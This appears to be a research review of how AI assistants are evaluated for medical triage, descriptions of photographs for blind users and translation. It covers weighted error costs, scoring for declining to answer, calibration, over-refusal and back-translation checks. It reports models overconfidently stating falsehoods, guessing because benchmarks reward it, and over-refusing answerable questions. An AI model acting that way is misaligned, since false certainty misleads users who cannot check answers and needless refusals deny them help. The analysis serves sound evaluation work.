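Suppose two assistants each advise 1,000 people to stay at home, see a doctor or go to the emergency department. Both are right 900 times. The cautious assistant tells 10 people with emergencies to see a doctor, and tells 90 people who could have stayed at home to go to the emergency department. The relaxed assistant tells 40 people with emergencies to see a doctor, and tells 60 people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor.

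Let each level of over-triage cost 1 and each level of under-triage cost *k*:

| Right advice | Assistant says: home | Assistant says: doctor | Assistant says: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor | *k* | 0 | 1 |
| Emergency | 2*k* | *k* | 0 |

The cautious assistant's total is 10*k* + 180, and the relaxed one's is 40*k* + 60.

| Cost of under-triage (*k*) | Cautious assistant | Relaxed assistant | Better |
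|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 140 | relaxed |
| 4 | 220 | 220 | equal |
| 10 | 280 | 460 | cautious |
| 20 | 380 | 860 | cautious |

The assistants change places at a weight of 4, but only because the cautious assistant's needless referrals are each off by two levels and so count for more. If every over-triage counted as 1 whatever its size, the cautious assistant would win at any *k* above 1, because two equally accurate assistants make the same number of errors and fewer of the cautious one's are under-triage. A table of weights that reflects only the direction of an error can therefore hide a trade-off. The vignettes in the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health had four levels, so the size of the error matters there too.

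The ratio *k*, the harm of a missed emergency divided by the harm of an unnecessary emergency visit, also determines what an assistant should do when it is unsure. If the choice is between "doctor" and "emergency", sending the person to the emergency department does less expected harm whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). With *k* = 2 the threshold is 33%, and with *k* = 20 it is just under 5%. Doctors who disagree about whether a patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should go to hospital may agree about the medicine and differ only on *k*. McKinney and colleagues describe a method called decision curve analysis, which calculates how much good a model does at many thresholds and compares it with treating everyone or no one, so an evaluator doesn't have to settle on one value of *k* first.

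### Who sets the weights

In HealthBench and NOHARM, physicians judged which advice was good or harmful. They know far better than patients what a missed diagnosis can lead to, but they don't bear all the consequences of bad advice. Wu and colleagues told their raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore financial harm. That is a reasonable way to get consistent ratings, but it understates the harm of a needless emergency visit to someone who has to pay for it or lose a day's wages. This is one reason to give affected users a say in the weights. The raters also came mainly from academic hospitals, whose specialists may order more tests than doctors elsewhere.

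Wu and colleagues, not the physicians, chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and took the lowest weights at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. This makes the leaderboard stable, which is useful, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones, because the ranking would be just as stable if the true ratio were 200.

Raters also disagree, and the agreement figures can understate how much this matters. Wu and colleagues report 95.5% agreement among their physicians on appropriate and inappropriate actions, but they count ratings within two points of each other as agreement, so 7, 8 and 9 agree. The weight for omitting an action is 1 if it is rated 7 and 24 if it is rated 9. By a stricter measure, all three ratings were identical or one differed by a single point in 84% of cases, though a single point can still triple the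 weight, from 8 to 24.

The researchers count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If one disagrees, the error counts as moderate. This keeps one alarmed rater from dominating the score, but an error that two of the three physicians consider severe gets a third of the weight of a severe error. For users who will never notice the error, one could argue for using the worst rating instead. Publishing the scores under both rules would show whether the choice matters.

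### Rare errors that could kill someone

Large weights make scores unstable when the errors are rare. Suppose an assistant makes one critical error per 1,000 answers on average, and each critical error has a weight of 25. In a test of 1,000 answers, there is a 37% chance that no critical error appears and a 26% chance that two or more do. Critical errors could add nothing to the assistant's total in one test and 50 points in the next.

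An assistant that makes no critical errors in a test may still make them in use. As a rule of thumb, if none appear in *n* independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 answers without a critical error, the rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such answers.

As in the ChatGPT Health test, variants of a case add less information than new cases would. NOHARM has 100 cases and ten variants of each, or 1,100 in total, but results for variants of the same case are strongly correlated (0.5 to 0.85). By the usual formula, the 1,100 are worth about as much as 116 to 183 independent cases. Wu and colleagues account for this in their margins of error.

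Asking the same question repeatedly helps evaluators find errors that an assistant makes only some of the time. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench scores for models from 2025 fall by a third when evaluators measure worst-case instead of average performance. Evaluators can also include dangerous cases more often than they occur in ordinary use, then adjust the results to reflect their actual frequency. This usually takes much less work than collecting 30,000 ordinary questions.

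Rare errors matter when an assistant has many users. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. If one in a million received a critically wrong answer, that would be 230 people a week. OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is a large improvement, but the figure counts a misspelled drug name and a tenfold overdose equally if the monitor flags both, so dangerous errors may have fallen by more or less than 71%. A monitor that looks for false statements would probably also miss most omissions.

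### Equal weights are weights too

One objection to weighting is that it makes value judgements look like measurements. For example, the score of 86.15 that AMBOSS reports for LiSA on NOHARM depends on a decision to count a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one. After seeing the results, a company could also choose weights that favour its own product.

The objection is correct, but it also applies to plain accuracy. Accuracy gives every error a weight of 1, so a wrong flavour of soup counts as much as a wrong dose of a heart medicine. Hardly anyone would choose those weights deliberately, and they seem neutral only because nobody had to write them down.

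Evaluators can avoid choosing weights to suit the results by publishing them before the test. They can also publish the number of errors of each severity, so that readers can see how the weights affect the scores and apply their own. Evaluators should also report results under several sets of weights, including equal weights, and under a rule that fails any assistant with more than a fixed number of critical errors. They should state the weight at which the ranking changes.

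The two invented assistants used earlier to explain expected harm show why this helps. One made 45 minor errors and 5 critical ones, and the other made 80 minor errors. For a user who notices none of them, the second assistant is better if a critical error counts more than seven times as much as a minor one. MQM's ratio is 25, NOHARM's is 24, and the largest that HealthBench's whole-number points allow is 10. People who disagree about the exact ratio can still agree that it is above seven. If the ranking changed at 15, the choice among these weights would decide the result, and the evaluator should say so and report no overall winner.

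## Scoring an assistant for declining to answer

Accuracy scores can reward an assistant for guessing at a blurred label, as can approval from raters who miss errors. An accuracy score counts only right answers, so a wrong guess and an honest "I can't tell" both score zero. A guess has some chance of being right, so an assistant gets the highest expected accuracy score by never declining.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave none. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained hallucinations. An expanded version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compared two OpenAI models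 on 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has a higher accuracy score than GPT-5 mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead comes from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

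### Penalties for wrong answers

The proposal in the 2025 paper is to add a rule to each question. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

**expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)**

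Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so answering beats declining exactly when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2.)

Examiners have long taken marks off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that examiners should tell the model about this rule, because otherwise it has no basis for deciding whether to guess.

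A February 2026 experiment tested how the rule affects a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system declines to answer.

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with check | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
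| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer choosing by accuracy would drop the check for all four models, while one choosing by the penalised score would keep it. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time can't catch every error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that a model asked the same question repeatedly can confidently repeat the same wrong answer.

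### A threshold for each user

Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the question, the product and the users. An evaluator with a particular group of users in mind can at least estimate that harm.

Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer, *c* the cost of an undetected error and *d* the detection rate. Suppose that errors the user notices cost nothing, and that declining is worth zero. Answering is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*c* on average, which is above zero when

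**p > c(1 − d) ÷ (b + c(1 − d))**

If *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 0.47, for a user who catches 90% of errors, and 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9, for a user who catches none. An assistant that is 70% sure of the strength on a box should therefore answer the first user but decline to answer the second, even though the photograph and the model are the same. In the notation of Kalai and colleagues, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.9 for the first user and 9 for the second.

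This treats declining as free, which it isn't for someone who has nobody else to ask. If each refusal costs the user *r*, answering only has to beat −*r*, and the threshold becomes

**(c(1 − d) − r) ÷ (b + c(1 − d))**

With *r* = 1, the second user's threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The first user's falls below zero, which would mean the assistant should answer every time. But someone who catches 90% of errors probably has another source of information, so their loss from a refusal is likely to be much less than 1.

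Noticed errors aren't really free either. If each one wastes time worth 0.5, the first user's threshold rises from 0.47 to 0.57.

Under the same scoring, with *c* = 9 and no penalty for refusing, o4-mini is the better of the two OpenAI models above only for someone who notices more than 99% of errors. If a refusal has a penalty of 1, the threshold drops to 87%. Hardly any of the detection rates that researchers have measured come close to either threshold, so choosing by accuracy would give nearly everyone in those experiments the wrong model.

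### Calibration

To use a threshold, an assistant needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to decline at the right times but doesn't ensure that its estimate is accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

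A model can be calibrated overall and still mislead a particular group. Suppose an assistant reads labels in 1,000 photographs and claims 90% confidence every time. It gets 95% right on 900 sharp photographs and 45% right on 100 blurred ones, so its overall accuracy is 90% and its calibration looks perfect. A blind user whose photographs are mostly blurred still hears "90%" each time, though more than half of the answers about blurred photographs are wrong. Evaluators therefore need to check calibration on the questions and photographs that their users send.

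Recent measurements of models' stated confidence are mostly discouraging. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) examined one model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer can change the number enough to reverse the decision to show the answer.

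### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. The models still answered almost every question. On very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions to answer or decline matched their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases.

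The researchers conclude that models often detect their own uncertainty but don't act on it. Their results on the hard questions only partly support this. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a typical gap of about 50 points between confidence and accuracy, so it often didn't seem to detect its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold outside the model, by discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below it. This improved all ten scores, but none reached zero, the score a model would get for declining every question.

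There is some evidence on the other side. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also argues that confidence influences whether models abstain.

But a model that declines more often isn't necessarily following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models hardly responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right.

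These models are far smaller than the ones behind popular assistants, so the numbers may not apply to them, though the method should. An evaluator who sees a model decline often should change the threshold and check whether the model's decisions change with it.

Moon also adjusted the models' confidence to match their accuracy on one set of trivia questions, then applied a threshold to it outside the models. On a different set, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than adding the "I abstain" line. A company that adjusts its assistant's confidence on sharp photographs could have the same problem with blurred ones.

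### Questions that a photograph or video can't answer

An assistant has good reason to decline when the picture does not contain the answer, or when it does but is too hard for the model. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) tests the first case on VizWiz, a collection of photographs taken by blind people, and uses the collection's own labels for unanswerable questions, which are the same for every model. It tests the second by asking models to identify dishes in food photographs. Each model is expected to decline on the pictures it repeatedly gets wrong, so each has its own list.

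In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed at home. A third of the questions were about things the video didn't show, so the only correct answer was that there wasn't enough information. An April 2026 article by Hildebrandt (2026), *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, drew attention to this research from Copenhagen.

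Seven small open models scored between 7.7% and 17.7% on this test's unanswerable questions. LLaVA-Video scored highest at describing objects (78.2%) and lowest at recognising unanswerable questions (7.7%). One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, even though the video didn't show it.

The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" when necessary. Every model improved, but most still scored 50% or less. The two that improved most, MiniCPM-V 2.6 and Phi-3.5 Vision, also began giving this reply to questions they could have answered.

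The scores may be somewhat too harsh. The instructions for writing unanswerable questions include examples such as "Is there an X in the image?", for which "no" seems a good reply if there is no X. The same instructions give "No" as the model answer to a question about whether there are mangoes next to a toy. It isn't clear how many questions this affects. The study scored whether answers were right, not how confident they sounded, so it doesn't directly test the claim by Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

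*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, September 2026) tested models, including newer commercial ones, on 300 questions about ordinary photographs. Half the questions were unanswerable because, for example, the detail they asked about was too small, hidden or out of frame. Each model either just answered the question or had to say, yes or no, whether the photograph contained the answer.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined when just answering | Unanswerable: recognised when asked to judge | Answerable: accepted when asked to judge |
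|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

These models can usually recognise an unanswerable question when asked to, but they rarely do so unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.4 mini made few mistakes on either kind of question. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected most of the answerable questions as well, so its 98.7% score is weak evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart.

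He and Chen found that a small open model's internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, even when the model answered both. They suspect that ordinary training rewards answering. Training two small models to decide first whether to answer raised the share of correct decisions from 57% to 86% in one and from 59% to 89% in the other.

None of the three commercial models is its company's strongest. AI models wrote the questions, and the researchers removed those whose wording gave away the right response, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use. The photographs don't come from blind people, but VisAssist, which uses videos from blind people, also found that models have trouble recognising when information is missing.

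### How people read expressions of doubt

An assistant can also answer and add that it isn't sure. This helps only if the doubt appears mainly on wrong answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the assistant hedges on 16 of the wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. A user who rejects every hedged answer gets a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the assistant hedges on all 100 answers, the user can only accept them all or reject them all.

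Real users may not react to hedges this way. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words that express certainty. People also tend to prefer answers that sound certain. One study cited in the paper found that a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust. Users might therefore trust an assistant's wrong answers more when it says "I'm fairly sure," perhaps because it sounds honest.

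*Believing without Seeing* (2025) proposes showing quality scores with a vision-language model's explanations, partly to help blind people decide how far to trust the explanations. The researchers warn of a similar problem with the scores, which is that users might rely on them too much. The study's participants were educated English speakers in the United States, and the researchers call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

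*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* recommends treating low confidence as a signal to check the answer elsewhere. That is sensible for a person who can check, but a blind person alone with a medicine box who hears "60% confident" has to decide whether to take the tablet without checking. Advice on how to retake the photograph, as in VisAssist, is probably more useful because they can act on it.

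### Over-refusal and false certainty

An assistant that declines too often can be as useless as one that guesses. In one example from Karamolegkou and colleagues, a question in English about a book's title got the right answer, but the same question in Greek got "Cannot be answered". A program that refused everything would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions, so evaluators have to include answerable ones and report results for the two groups separately.

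He and Chen's results can illustrate the trade-off. Imagine 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unanswerable, roughly the share in VisAssist. Assume, generously, that every answer to an answerable question is right and scores 1. Assume also that every answer to an unanswerable question is an error, which scores −9 if the user misses it. In the rows marked "judging first", the system answers only the questions that the model has judged answerable.

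| Total benefit to a user who | catches 90% of errors | catches none | catches none, and each refusal costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, just answering | 821 | 107 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, judging first | 801 | 716 | 537 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, just answering | 807 | 179 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, judging first | 688 | 662 | 356 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, just answering | 793 | 102 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, judging first | 344 | 334 | −319 |

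Judging first makes all three models worse for the user who catches most errors and better for the one who catches none. When the penalty for refusing is high, it still helps with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it does more harm than good once the penalty exceeds about 0.38. The real totals would differ because He and Chen chose hard questions and models also make mistakes on answerable ones.

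For users who cannot check the answers, false certainty is usually more dangerous than declining to answer, but only if the assistant can tell which questions to decline. An assistant that refuses to discuss any medicines doesn't meet that condition, because it turns away people with clear photographs as well as people with blurred ones.

Scoring every reply as right, wrong or declined also leaves out useful replies in between. Kalai and colleagues call these three categories incomplete, and mention that an assistant can omit a doubtful detail or ask a question instead. A partial answer such as "This is ibuprofen, but I can't read the strength" would tell a blind person which of two boxes holds the painkiller, and that they still need to find out the dose.

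## Substitute checks for people who cannot see or read the source

A blind person whose assistant can't read the strength on a box of tablets may try the same photograph in a second app. Someone sending a message in a language they can't read may use machine translation to turn it back into their own language. These are substitute checks, used in place of looking at the box or reading the message.

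A substitute check works if people who use it accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they would without it. Their opinion of the tool isn't enough to show that it works. Carpuat and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which seeing a message translated back into the original language made people more confident in the translation they were about to send, but the translations were no better.

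### Reading a translation with no check

Most of the evidence is about translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., managed without a tool for checking translations. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages, each in Spanish with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant.

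The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and each visitor saw only one kind of error: awkward English, a harmless change of meaning, or one that suggested the wrong picture. In one message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on a wall.

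Visitors who were fluent in Spanish noticed every kind of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but neither kind of error that changed the meaning. Those with no Spanish didn't reliably notice any errors, even the awkward English, which other English speakers had spotted when the researchers tried out the material. Misleading errors made both less fluent groups choose the wrong picture more often, without lowering their confidence.

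Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and they were spread over three kinds of error, so the study could have missed a modest ability to notice mistakes. The result is firmer for the 353 visitors who knew some Spanish, which wasn't enough for them to notice mistakes even with the original on the screen. Visitors who had lost points to a misleading error were more likely to try comparing the two texts, but this didn't work without good Spanish.

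### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a translation back into the original language. An English speaker translates instructions into Spanish for a neighbour, has a machine translate the Spanish into English, and compares the two English texts. If "do not take with alcohol" comes back as "take with alcohol", one of the two translations contains an error.

A bad translation can also look right when it is translated back into English. The English word "discharge" can mean fluid from a wound or leaving hospital, and Spanish has separate words for these, "secreción" and "alta". Suppose the instructions tell a patient to call the doctor about any discharge, and the software translates this as "alta". The Spanish is nonsense, but "alta" translates back as "discharge", so the English speaker sees the sentence they wrote.

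The second translation can also hide an error in the first. Translation systems tend to produce likely sentences, so a garbled Spanish word may come back as the English word that the context suggests. In other cases, the second translation introduces an error of its own, causing a false alarm about a good first translation.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, estimated how often translation errors disappear in back-translation. They used GPT-4o to plant errors in translations of COVID-19 material from English into five languages, then used Google Translate to translate the results back into English. GPT-4 judged whether each planted error was still visible. About 12% of harmful additions, 13% of omissions and 10% of altered meanings had disappeared, as had 17% of omissions in Tagalog.

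The researchers expected a good system to hide few errors, and at worst to add new ones that make users too cautious. These figures suggest that was somewhat optimistic, though they are approximate because a model did the judging. Most of the planted errors reversed a statement or added or removed words. Choosing the wrong meaning of "discharge" is a different kind of mistake, and probably one of the most likely to go unnoticed in the round trip.

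Another, simpler limit is that back-translation helps the person who wrote the original but not a recipient who cannot read it. Someone who reads only English, for example, gains nothing from seeing the English translation of a Polish letter turned back into Polish.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a correct translation to compare it with. Typically, researchers train a model on translations that people have rated or marked for errors. Given an original and a new translation, the model produces a score, and some versions also highlight the words most likely to be wrong. A score of 0.82 is little help to someone sending a translated message, because the possible error could be in a comma or a medication dose. Highlights show where the error might be, but they mark words in the language the sender can't read.

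*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru et al., 2023), an early comparison of the two methods, found that quality estimates improved physicians' reliance on translations overall but missed the most severe errors, which back-translation was better at revealing. Translation systems have changed a great deal since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a tool can improve the average decision while leaving the most dangerous errors in place. Evaluators therefore need to report detection separately for each level of severity.

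### AskQE

AskQE, the method that Ki and colleagues introduced in the same paper, tries to show senders what an error would change. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the original English sentence into short facts, and a smaller model discards any that contradict the sentence.
2. Another language model writes questions based on the sentence and the remaining facts.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
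4. The model that wrote the questions answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages their similarity.

Suppose the original is "Take one tablet twice a day with food, and stop if you get a rash", and the Spanish translation tells the patient to continue if they get a rash. (This example is invented.)

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
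|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should you take each time? | One | One |
| How often should you take them? | Twice a day | Twice a day |
| What should you take them with? | Food | Food |
| What should you do if you get a rash? | Stop | Continue |

A sender who reads the table can see the problem at once. It is easy to miss in the average score, which is 0.75 because three of the four answers match. A harmless rewording can score lower than that. In one of the paper's examples, "Wash your hands" came back as "Clean your hands" and "Throw it away" as "Discard it", which scores 0 when counting exact matches and only 0.53 when counting shared words.

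On the planted errors, the average score for shared words was 0.84 for misspellings, 0.75 for omissions and 0.48 for altered meanings. One altered translation swapped the numbers of patients with and without underlying conditions, and four of the five answers changed. Harmful additions scored 0.81, the same as harmless ones. The questions come from the original, so they may not cover a sentence that the translation added.

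The differences nearly disappeared with errors that translation systems had made on their own. Ki and colleagues used 5,216 biomedical sentences in five languages that professional translators had marked for errors. Translations with no real errors averaged 0.74 and those with critical errors averaged 0.69, a gap too small to judge a single translation by its score.

The paper also simulated decisions without human participants. A rule accepted or rejected each translation based on its AskQE score, and the researchers compared the rule's decisions with the translators' markings. The rule was right 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for the best other method.

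Despite this apparent success, the rule must have accepted nearly all the translations with critical or major errors. The simulation treated any such translation as one to reject, but according to the appendix, 138 of the 141 critical errors and 2,102 of the 2,126 major ones were in translations where the rule and the professionals disagreed. A cruder rule, which rejected a translation only after about five mismatched answers, was right 74.19% of the time. It can hardly have rejected anything, because the average sentence has only 3.4 questions. Accepting almost every translation apparently gives about 75% accuracy on this collection, and the best AskQE rule did little better.

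### Whether these tools improve people's decisions

A person looking at the table of answers can see that the one changed answer is about a rash, which the score doesn't show. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested the table and three other kinds of help on people. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72.

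Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. They had to decide whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. Participants first decided without help, then decided again with one of the following:

- error highlights from a quality estimation system
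- a short assessment of the translation by Llama 3, a language model
- a back-translation
- an AskQE table, with matching answers in orange and different ones in blue

The next table uses the paper's counts of how decisions changed. (The paper's own averages differ from these by up to two percentage points.)

| Help | Safe translations accepted, before → after | Unsafe translations rejected, before → after |
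|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 73% → 75% | 47% → 54% |
| Model's assessment | 73% → 69% | 53% → 68% |
| Back-translation | 69% → 81% | 51% → 62% |
| AskQE table | 78% → 85% | 54% → 69% |

The highlights didn't significantly improve decisions, which isn't surprising, since they marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. The model's assessment helped people catch unsafe translations but also led them to reject more of the safe ones, so part of its effect was to make people more suspicious of translations in general. Back-translation and the AskQE table improved decisions about both safe and unsafe translations.

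The paper favours the AskQE table, whose users ended with the highest overall accuracy, 76.5% against 71.6% for back-translation. But the AskQE group was already ahead before getting any help, and both groups improved by about 11 points. Sensitivity, which combines detections and false alarms, rose by about 0.67 for both, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the other two kinds of help. With 18 people in each group, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either method over the other.

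The study gives a reason to distrust ratings. Participants gave back-translation, the AskQE table and the model's assessment the same average rating for helpfulness, 4.39 out of 5. An evaluator with only those ratings would have missed that one of the tools made people reject good translations.

The AskQE table helps, but it does not replace being able to read Spanish. Participants who had it still accepted 31% of the unsafe translations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are unsafe, a lower share than in the experiment. At the rates in the table above, a sender with no help would share 46 of the unsafe translations and send 198 safe ones for unnecessary review. With the AskQE table, the sender would share 31 unsafe translations and send 135 safe ones for review.

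The test also somewhat favored AskQE. Its sentences came from the collection the researchers had used to develop the method, and six of the ten unsafe translations contained altered meanings, the kind of error the method shows most clearly. A harder test would include many errors that disappear in back-translation and report their results separately. A table full of orange answers could leave people worse off than no table, because it gives them a reason to trust a bad translation.

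All the participants acted as senders. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation wouldn't suit people who read only the translation, and that the table would have to be redesigned for them. The museum visitors were readers, as are most patients who get a translated leaflet, so the best-tested tools don't yet serve either group.

### Medical leaflets in eight languages

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) used back-translation to evaluate newer models without human readers. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 English documents for patients, half about vaccines and half about cancer, into Spanish, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese, Korean, Arabic, Tagalog and Haitian Creole. The same model then translated each document back without access to the original, and a program scored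 how close the two English versions were in meaning, from 0 to 1.

The models' averages ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. Haitian Creole (0.955) and Tagalog (0.950) scored about as high as Spanish (0.954), although models have far less text in those languages to learn from. That is encouraging, because a 2024 study of hospital discharge instructions found more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese. The languages with plentiful text still scored higher (0.879 against 0.837) on another measure, which compared the models' translations with professional ones.

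A model might reverse its own mistakes when translating back, so the researchers also had different models do the return translation. The average score changed by only 0.001, which rules out this source of inflated scores. But a different model would be just as likely to translate "alta" back as "discharge", so the check can still miss that error.

The professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, below the 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5's own translations. Claude may be more faithful than professional translators, but it seems at least as likely that translations score higher when they stay close to the English wording, and professionals rephrase things so that patients will understand them.

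The score also covers a whole document, so one wrong word hardly affects it. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may miss an invented dosage or a "take" that has become "do not take". Their results are good evidence that current models preserve the general meaning of patient leaflets. They can't show how many leaflets contain an error that could hurt someone, and no patient or clinician made a decision based on them.

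### Showing blind users how descriptions vary

Blind people have no equivalent of back-translation that they could use to check a description of a photograph. Many instead run the same photograph through several apps and compare the results. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates this comparison. The tool has GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe a picture three times, and another model combines the nine descriptions. Users get a summary of where the models agree, where they disagree and which details only one model included. They also get a merged description that shows the alternatives side by side, such as "a small side table (56%) or a nightstand (11%)".

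Fifteen people tried it, nine totally blind and six with some light perception. The researchers chose nine difficult pictures, including blurred photographs, a map and a chart. Each participant got a single description for three pictures, the full list of nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version for the rest. They had four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, then rated how reliable the information seemed.

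| Result over 45 tasks each | Single description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculation correctly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average perceived reliability, 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants correctly flagged about five times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. Wrong flags also rose, from 5 to 13, but fell from 22% to 13% of all flags about false or speculative claims, so participants were not just objecting to everything.

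The fivefold increase doesn't mean participants detected errors at five times the rate, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and presumably more false ones. To calculate a detection rate, the researchers would have needed to count every error in each version, including the ones nobody noticed. A fairer comparison would ask participants in all three conditions the same question about the picture, such as what strength is on the bottle, and check whether they accept a wrong answer.

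The fall in perceived reliability is also hard to interpret. The researchers had picked pictures that models struggle with, so lower trust was appropriate. If trust fell as much for sharp photographs that all the models described correctly, the tool would be making people doubt accurate descriptions.

Without the tool, people had few ways to judge whether a description was accurate. One participant thought the description of a chart was very reliable because it contained no hedging words, although it had some of the most factual errors in the study. When people had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreement between them, which was the reason for 97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the combined version. This sometimes misled them, as when one participant flagged a true statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions.

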